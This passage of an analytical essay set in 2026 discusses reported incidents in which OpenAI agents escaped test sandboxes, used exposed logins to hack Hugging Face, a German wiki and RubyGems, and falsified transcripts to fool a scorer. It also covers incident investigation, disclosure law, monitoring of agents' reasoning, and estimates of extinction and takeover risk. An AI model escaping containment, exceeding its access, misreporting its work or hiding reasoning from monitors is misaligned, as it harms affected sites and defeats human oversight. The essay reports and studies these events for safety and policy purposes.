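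They have also become more cautious about AI that improves itself. In 2025 they wrote that their framework would hold even for such AI, because many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI. Narayanan (2026) says in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and gives self-improvement as an example. He published this three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so the incident cannot explain the change. He still defended the basic framework in October in *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), an episode of The Ezra Klein Show.

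### What would count against each side

Narayanan and Kapoor made some testable predictions. They would be wrong about human ability if AI clearly beat trained teams at forecasting elections or at persuading people to make serious sacrifices. They would be wrong about adoption if hospitals or power companies quickly handed important decisions to systems with no record of reliability. The control argument would be weakened most if agents broke out of a laboratory that had properly applied the known safeguards, because negligence would not explain the failure. A disaster that was the first sign of a new kind of misbehaviour would contradict the continuity hypothesis.

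People who expect a catastrophe should worry less if severe misbehaviour keeps falling as models become more capable, especially in situations that the models do not recognise as tests. They should also worry less if monitors catch a growing share of deliberate attempts to evade them. The warning scale from the Institute for Security and Technology offers a rough measure. Level 1 covers warning signs that appear only in research or controlled tests, and the July incidents reached Level 2. If much more capable agents were in use for several years and nothing rose above Level 1, that would favour the sceptics.

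A period with no reported incidents would be harder to interpret if nobody outside the companies could look for hidden ones. Incidents might have been concealed, or there might have been none, and telling which would take investigators with access to the companies' own logs.

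## What the response to the 2026 incidents shows about learning from accidents

After an air crash, American law gives outside investigators access to company records, whereas people investigating an AI incident have to ask the company for its records. Airline deaths have fallen a long way since the 1970s, partly because crash investigators found the causes of one crash after another and regulators made the industry fix them.

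A small accident makes a large one less likely only if the large one would have had the same cause, and if people notice the small accident, find its cause and remove it in time. Precautions against falls and cuts, for example, do little to prevent explosions. BP took its improving record on everyday injuries as a sign that its American refineries were safe, but in March 2005 an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 workers.

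### How aviation learns from crashes

American airlines must immediately report every accident to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), along with some near misses, such as a fire in flight. The NTSB neither runs nor regulates airlines, so it has no decisions of its own to defend. It sets the scope of each investigation and can demand documents and testimony. The airline and the manufacturer lend it engineers, who work under its direction. The NTSB can only recommend changes, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can make them compulsory and ground planes that lack them.

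Investigators and regulators can act quickly after an accident. On 4 November 2025, a UPS cargo plane lost its left engine while taking off from Louisville, Kentucky, and crashed, killing 15 people. Within days, more than 500 people had joined the response or the investigation, according to AVweb's *NTSB Friday Updates on UPS MD-11 Crash*, and investigators were examining the engine at a secure site. Four days after the crash, the FAA grounded planes of that type until they passed an inspection.

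But there had been a warning 14 years earlier. In January 2026, the NTSB reported that Boeing had known by 2011 of four failures of a part in the same engine mounting, on three other planes. Boeing had told airlines about the failures but judged that they would not endanger a flight.

Investigators need accurate records. The FAA requires commercial aircraft to carry a flight data recorder and a cockpit voice recorder, as Tom's Hardware's *Investigators recover black boxes from UPS plane crash, detail data recovery process* explains, and the UPS plane's recorders held usable data even after a fire charred them. Investigators also need people to speak candidly, so American law keeps cockpit audio out of the NTSB's public files and bars the use of the board's conclusions in lawsuits for damages. In 2026, members of the public reconstructed audio of the UPS crew from images in one of those files.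 One of them did it in about ten minutes using AI, according to NPR's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* (2026). The NTSB responded by temporarily taking down its public files on every crash.

A full investigation usually takes a year or more. This works in aviation because an aircraft type stays in service for decades, so the findings still apply when they are published. But an AI company may replace its leading model several times in a year. Investigation also works only if people survive the accident, so it cannot protect against the kind of failure Yudkowsky and Soares mean when they say there is only one try.

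### Early warnings and OpenAI's repairs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that aviation and medicine collect data on near misses as well as accidents, which helps investigators find causes that many cases share. OpenAI had several near misses before the Hugging Face attack in July. According to its technical report, agents in an unrelated experiment used logins they had found exposed online to set up a small application on Hugging Face's site on 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack. OpenAI has no evidence that the two incidents were connected. In September, it confirmed that its agents had also attacked RubyGems, a software service, about two months before the Hugging Face attack, though it said they had carried out only "benign tasks" (80,000 Hours).

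OpenAI repaired its package server in early July, which closed one way out but did not address why the agents were looking for one.

OpenAI went further after the Hugging Face attack. It encrypted the main model's weights and locked its own researchers out of them. It also said it had paused some aspects of training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). In late August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The slowdown was also a response to early evidence that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules (Virtualization Review, 2026, *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach, Adds New Safeguards*).

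OpenAI is redesigning its test environments on the assumption that agents may break through any one part of them. High-risk work must now run behind two separate layers of network restrictions. AI monitors must also read the reasoning of agents that use tools in training or testing and run on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. An hour would have been soon enough at Hugging Face, where the agents took nearly 13 hours to gain administrator-level access, but it might be too slow for faster agents.

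OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This may overstate how well they work, because OpenAI had adjusted them after the attack. The monitors also depend on readable reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*.

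The company's training now also rewards models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely, and new exercises teach them to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them. These changes may matter more than stronger sandboxes. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Ajeya Cotra calls securing test environments alone a "losing battle", because agents with the same motives will be much more capable six months later.

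### Disclosure and outside access

OpenAI quickly disclosed some incidents. It announced its part in the Hugging Face attack a day after discovering it. The day before that announcement, it had described a smaller case in which a model escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)).

OpenAI did not disclose the German wiki incident until outsiders had found it. Seetharaman and Satter reported for Reuters, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, that OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks. Four people told them that some OpenAI investigators had wanted to look into such behaviour more widely but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation and said that the wiki had nothing to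 do with Hugging Face. It later argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such cases, and promised to publish its own framework. Congressman Pat Ryan said that he and a colleague had asked OpenAI after the July attack whether it knew of similar cases, and that it had refused to answer.

Outsiders can fill only part of this gap. A volunteer group called Swarmchasers traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). The volunteers could read the posts but usually could not tell whose agents had written them, because agents have no equivalent of an aircraft's registration number to identify their operators.

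OpenAI also set the terms of the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. It chose the dates, and METR and Redwood Research agreed to a list of seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request. To protect trade secrets, OpenAI let the investigators quote only 30 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. Unlike a flight recorder, the transcripts did not include the time of each action, so the investigators had to reconstruct the times. Locking away the main model had made it safer, but it prevented the investigators from running the model to test whether the agents would have behaved differently with other instructions.

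Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared this to a crash investigation in which someone had already destroyed the wreckage and the investigators had only days to read the logs. The comparison is a little unfair, since OpenAI kept the weights and twice invited the investigators back to study more data. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, described a problem that more generous terms would not solve. Groups like METR need companies to let them in again, so they must weigh how much scrutiny they can apply without losing access. Krueger wants dozens of independent people to have as much time and access as they need.

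The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises a more thorough kind of inquiry that METR had proposed in late July. Companies would record all incidents of this kind, and independent researchers would lead or review the investigations of the worst ones. The researchers could run the models involved, read full transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They might also train versions of a model without some of the data, to see which parts had caused the behaviour. METR thinks a full inquiry could take weeks or months. In its actual six-day investigation, METR had transcripts and interviews but no access to the main model or its training data, which would have been the most useful for finding causes.

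### What the law requires companies to report

American transparency laws "wouldn't actually cover these events", Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Nolan. The most important of them is California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, which applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. An incident counts if at least one of these is true:

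- Someone dies or suffers an injury because the developer lost control of a model, or because someone gained unauthorised access to its weights.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The law defines such a risk by the possibility of one incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

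The 2026 incidents injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, but the rule on deception might apply to the Hugging Face attack. The agents falsified parts of their transcripts and got around OpenAI's controls during a test designed to measure hacking rather than deception. OpenAI could answer that the agents meant to fool only the scorer. The company would have more trouble denying that the risk had increased, because it called the attack a warning that loss-of-control incidents were now possible. Johnston is probably right about most of the incidents, but the Hugging Face attack is a borderline case.

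The European Union's AI Act covers more models. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and requires developers of such models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets reporting deadlines that start when a developer learns its model was involved.

| Incident | Deadline for the first report |
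|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The Hugging Face attack looks like a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI discovered its part on 20 July, so it would have had until 25 July to report it. However, the Act exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market, and an unreleased model did most of the damage. The European Commission has confirmed that OpenAI sent it a report on the wiki incident but would not say when, so outsiders can't tell whether the report was on time. The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August, after both incidents.

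### The letter, the lawsuit and the two governments

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's announcement, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to 80,000 Hours, it had 1,386 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. The signatories warned that AI development might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems" (quoted in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing AI development. The Decoder notes in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* that they did not ask for a pause.

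The signatories asked governments for help because their companies face what Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls a prisoner's dilemma. Each company might prefer that everyone slow down, but a company that slows down alone loses its lead, and its rivals may build the dangerous system anyway. An agreement would help only if each company could check that the others were complying, and the letter says the tools to do this do not exist.

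OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay with the same title, arguing that AI companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed. Both companies still released new models after this, including Astra in September and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. These releases did not break any promise in the letter, which had called for the means to slow down later. In August, over 100 companies also signed a non-binding pledge to cooperate against AI-driven cyberattacks.

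Some politicians wanted a stronger response. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called the agents' behaviour "a warning shot to us all" and urged the companies to coordinate the pace of development.

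In November, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced AI models. The defendants are OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The suit relies on California's unfair business practice laws and cites company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Even if it fails, it gives those leaders a reason to be less frank about the dangers in future. Aviation partly avoids this problem by keeping the NTSB's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages.

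The letter had asked the American government to take the lead, but President Donald Trump opposes strict rules. On 14 September, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. He later accepted that AI's dangers need careful management, but told foreign leaders on 19 November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, 2026, *Trump warns against robust regulations*). China's economic planning agency said in November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). That month, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. None of these statements commits either country to slowing down or to letting the other check its laboratories.

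### Whether warning shots help

People who find warning shots reassuring can cite real changes after July. OpenAI found that its training had been accidentally rewarding certain habits, added monitors where it had none and delayed expensive work. The attack also led Anthropic to discover incidents of its own. A much more capable system might have exposed the same weaknesses with far worse results.

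But the warnings in May and June had changed little. The July attack drew a larger response partly because it hit another company, which noticed and told the public. A failure that stays inside a company, or on a website that nobody watches, creates much less pressure to fix it.

Cotra (2026) argues in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that there may not be another warning as clear. Later agents might hide from people more carefully than the July agents did, and companies might fix the visible problem without removing its cause.

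Repairs can also select for failures that are hard to see. Suppose a model has 90 clumsy bad habits and 10 well-hidden ones, and each round of monitoring and retraining finds and removes 90 percent of the clumsy habits and 10 percent of the hidden ones. The first round finds 82 bad habits, the second finds 9 and the third finds fewer than 2. The company would seem to have nearly solved the problem, but about 7 of the 10 hidden habits would remain. The model would be safer than before, because it would have far fewer bad habits, but the company would underestimate the remaining danger if it judged by how few it was still finding.

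People may also get used to failures that do little harm. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttles' booster rockets on several flights. Each shuttle returned safely, and NASA came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. The night before Challenger's launch, engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals fail, but felt that managers were asking them to prove it was unsafe to fly. The seals failed, and all seven astronauts died.

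The public had not grown used to AI incidents by September, when a YouGov poll found that half of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race. Growing used to them may be a greater danger among the staff who handle alerts every day. OpenAI's on-call staff let the test continue after the alert in June. Under the new rule for severe alerts, they would have to establish that the alarm was false before letting work continue.

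## How experts and forecasters estimate the risk of extinction

The September YouGov poll measured how many Americans worry that AI will end the human race, not how likely they think it is. People in the field often estimate that likelihood and call it p(doom), short for "probability of doom". Their estimates range from far below 1 percent to above 99 percent, partly because they disagree and partly because they are answering different questions.

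### The survey of AI researchers

The most quoted figure, 5 percent, comes from a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reported answers from 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI venues. Each received one of three questions, chosen at random, about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

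| Cause named in the question | Researchers | Median answer | Answers of 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| People's inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Losing control is only one way in which AI advances could lead to this outcome, so the second question should have received lower answers than the first, but its median was twice as high. The doubling makes the difference look larger than it is, because people favour round numbers and a shift of four points in the last column was enough to move the median from 5 to 10. Still, subtracting one answer from the other would not show how much of the risk these researchers attribute to accidents.

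Their answers about timing depended even more on wording. They gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked about every occupation instead of every task, they gave the same chance by 2116.

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part because of how the survey framed its questions, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If many unworried researchers did the same, the survey's risk estimate would be too high. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the invitation did not mention risk and that about 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it. The median estimate was also 5 percent among respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines. So activists probably did not produce the figure, but these respondents have little authority on the question.

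University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in the summer of 2024, and 54 percent saw more benefits than risks in AI (Tech Brew, 2025). Only 3 percent named existential risks when asked what one thing worried them most. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team took this to suggest that researchers are not concerned about such risks. That conclusion doesn't follow, because someone can give extinction a 5 percent chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here.

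### Superforecasters and AI experts

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked about the risk of extinction alone, by 2100. According to Mandel (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*, the median estimate for extinction caused by AI was 0.38 percent among 89 superforecasters and 3 percent among 32 AI experts. Superforecasters thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. The AI experts' estimate for AI was also about five times the nuclear experts' estimate for nuclear weapons.

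Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a few years, but their recent record on AI is poor. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Forecasters who misjudged the speed of progress have not necessarily misjudged the danger, and no extinction forecast can be scored in time to settle the question. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* that nobody yet knows whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views on long-term existential risk.

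Discussion has not closed the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, later brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk from AI. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20 percent, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent.

### Forecasts from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked them how likely AI was to kill more than 10 percent of the world's people, about 820 million, within a five-year period. The median expert gave this a 0.3 percent chance of happening by 2030 and a 2 percent chance by 2050 (*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026).

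In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, estimates of the risk depended heavily on the pace of AI progress. The median expert put the risk by 2100 at 2 percent if AI was still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10 percent if by then it matched or surpassed the best people at mental and physical work. Forecasters reasoned that faster progress leaves less time to adapt. If that is right, superforecasters who underestimate the pace of progress will also tend to underestimate the risk.

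The same experts gave a 62 percent chance that AI would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050. That is about 30 times the chance they gave to a global catastrophe. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting before a much larger one happened.

Estimates of the risk depend on who answers as well as on the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at a public event at Harvard University gave a median answer between 40 and 60 percent to a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Researchers cannot treat such an audience as typical, because people who attend a talk on extinction tend to be worried already. In a survey before a summit on existential risk in February 2026, the median was 25 percent among 59 respondents, many of whom work on preventing such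 a catastrophe.

### What the numbers count

Few of these questions separate extinction from disempowerment, and even fewer separate accidents from misuse. The AI Impacts questions combine extinction with disempowerment, which might kill nobody. The tournament counted only extinction, but from any use of AI, including a terrorist's release of an AI-designed virus. The 2026 panel's threshold could be met with up to 90 percent of people still alive.

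Statements by well-known people are even harder to compare. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from 46 percent to 99.9 percent and notes that many give no time limit and that people mean different things by "doom." The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave the 46 percent figure in a 2023 post as the probability that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. In the same post, he gave 22 percent for an AI takeover and 20 percent for most people dying within those ten years.

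In an interview quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of something going "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 percent. This often-quoted range covers both model failures and harm done by people, organisations and states. The Forecasting Research Institute has since attributed to him an estimate of a 25 percent chance of human extinction, a much narrower outcome.

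### Carlsmith's calculation

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke the risk into steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). His estimate concerns AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended, so it comes closer than any survey to the risk of a catastrophic accident. It covers the permanent disempowerment of humanity by 2070, whether or not people die. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The last two columns change the probabilities of steps 3 and 5 by 20 percentage points to show how much the result depends on them.

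| Step | Carlsmith | Both lower | Both higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build AI that plans, understands power and outperforms people at important tasks | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20% | 60% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 65% | 65% |
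| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 20% | 60% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| **All six** | **5%** | **1.3%** | **12%** |

Two changes that many people would consider modest change the result by a factor of nine. Carlsmith first made the estimate in 2021 and had raised it to more than 10 percent by May 2022.

The calculation is more useful for showing where experts disagree than for its total. Yudkowsky and Soares would consider step 3 nearly certain, while Narayanan and Kapoor would give step 5 a very low probability because they think people can limit what AI can reach. Step 5 is also the hardest to judge. A trillion dollars of damage would be evidence that people were bad at controlling these systems, which raises the chance that they would fail again. But it would also be a very strong warning, which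 could lead people to prevent another failure.

The AI Impacts survey offers some indirect evidence on step 4. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems would have each of eleven traits in 2043. Taking actions to gain power was the only trait that the median researcher thought less than 50% likely.

### Estimates from past events

Another approach starts from how often similar events, known as a reference class, have happened. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff collected several reference classes and found that they supported probabilities of extinction from AGI by 2070 ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

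If AGI belongs with other proposed threats to human survival, such as asteroids and exploding stars, the average risk over 50 years is about 0.005 percent. If it is closer to the arrival of a more intelligent species, the average is 6.7 percent, more than a thousand times as high, because many large animals died out soon after people reached their part of the world. The data cannot settle which comparison is right, because that depends on whether AGI would act more like an asteroid or a competing species, and the two sides already disagreed about that.

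The class of threatening inventions has a different problem, which is that none of them has ever caused human extinction. Freitas-Groff therefore used a standard formula that starts with an assumption and adjusts it as evidence comes in. After *n* inventions without an extinction, his starting assumption gives the next one a probability of

0.5 / (*n* + 1).

The estimate is about 6 percent after seven inventions and 0.6 percent after 81, close to the two ends of the range he reports for this class. The result depends on the starting assumption and on whether, for example, all nuclear weapons count as one invention or several. A long run of survival is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be left to record an extinction.

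Critics call this "reference-class tennis" because each side picks the class that suits it. Freitas-Groff answers that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise shows which comparison a person has to accept to reach a high or low number. He also estimated an average probability of 16 to 26 percent that AGI would take control of much of what people now have, which is far higher than his estimate for extinction.

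### Whether such numbers mean anything

People can check a weather forecaster's 10 percent chance of rain by seeing whether it rains on about a tenth of such days, but they can't check p(doom), the estimated probability of an AI catastrophe, that way. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who has given a figure of 10 to 20 percent, told CNN that anyone offering such a number is "really just making a wild guess" (reported by Axios). Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. In response, Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, asks why people don't just "make up a number", and Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that a percentage gives a wild claim the authority of science. Shendruk's article misstates Hubinger's timeframe as "by 2030".

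The critics' best evidence is an experiment that AI Impacts discusses. Researchers told people the odds of some rare events, such as 1 in 300,000 for being killed by lightning, then asked them to give the probability of extinction as "1 in X". The answers were almost a million times lower than answers to the ordinary question. AI Impacts replies that this was a single surprising result, and that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject do not give lower numbers than others. It also doubts that someone who meant one in a million would write 5 percent rather than 0 or 1 percent. These are fair points, but even an effect a thousandth as large would matter.

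AI Impacts does not claim that its figures are reliable. It defends the surveys by arguing that every decision to rush or restrict a technology already relies on a guess about the future, and that the guesses of many informed people are better than an unstated one. The surveys also disprove the once-common claim that nobody who works on AI is worried.

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) makes a similar case based on the number of lives at stake. He calculates that lowering the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives on average. But applying this calculation to a project requires estimating how much the project would lower the risk, which is at least as hard as estimating the risk itself.

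Some decisions need a more precise risk estimate than others. If a precaution would remove a tenth of the risk and cost one ten-thousandth of what a catastrophe would destroy, it is worth taking when the risk is above 0.1 percent, so even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent justifies it. If it would cost a hundredth, the risk has to be above 10 percent, and the decision depends on which group is right. Better disease surveillance is plausibly in the cheaper category. A worldwide ban on advanced AI could be in the more expensive one, so its supporters need much firmer estimates than anyone has.

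### Forecasts after July 2026

No major panel appears to have published answers to the same question from both before and after the July attacks. The 2026 expert panel finished in June, and the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) had also closed its survey of 111 national security practitioners before the attacks. Over half of those practitioners already thought the risk of a catastrophe from loss of control was high enough to affect their support for pushing ahead. The survey's lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, said in IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* that the incidents would surely have influenced the results.

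Opinion among AI researchers may be shifting towards slowing AI development. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, 35 percent of Grace and colleagues' respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic. The questions and samples differed, so this comparison can't show how much opinion changed, or whether the July attacks changed it.

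News about AI has affected some forecasts much more than others. According to Mandel, users of the forecasting site Metaculus halved their estimate of the chance that anyone would solve alignment before an early form of AGI arrived, from 10 to 5 percent, in the nine months after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. By contrast, the median estimate of the chance of extremely bad outcomes in the AI Impacts surveys was 5 percent in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

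The attacks should raise an estimate of the risk more if they would be surprising in a world where AI turns out safe. Someone who starts at 5 percent and thinks such attacks are twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one should move to about 9.5 percent. The estimate should hardly change if the person expected clumsy, visible failures whether or not AI turns out safe.

AI models may soon supply the missing before-and-after figures. In September, the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard on which leading models forecast catastrophic risks every week, but it started too late to include a forecast from before July. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 language models gave a median answer of 10 percent to the first AI Impacts question, with nine in ten answers between 3.5 and 15.8 percent.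 The models had learned from much of the same text, probably including many of the human guesses, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 241 independent forecasters would be.
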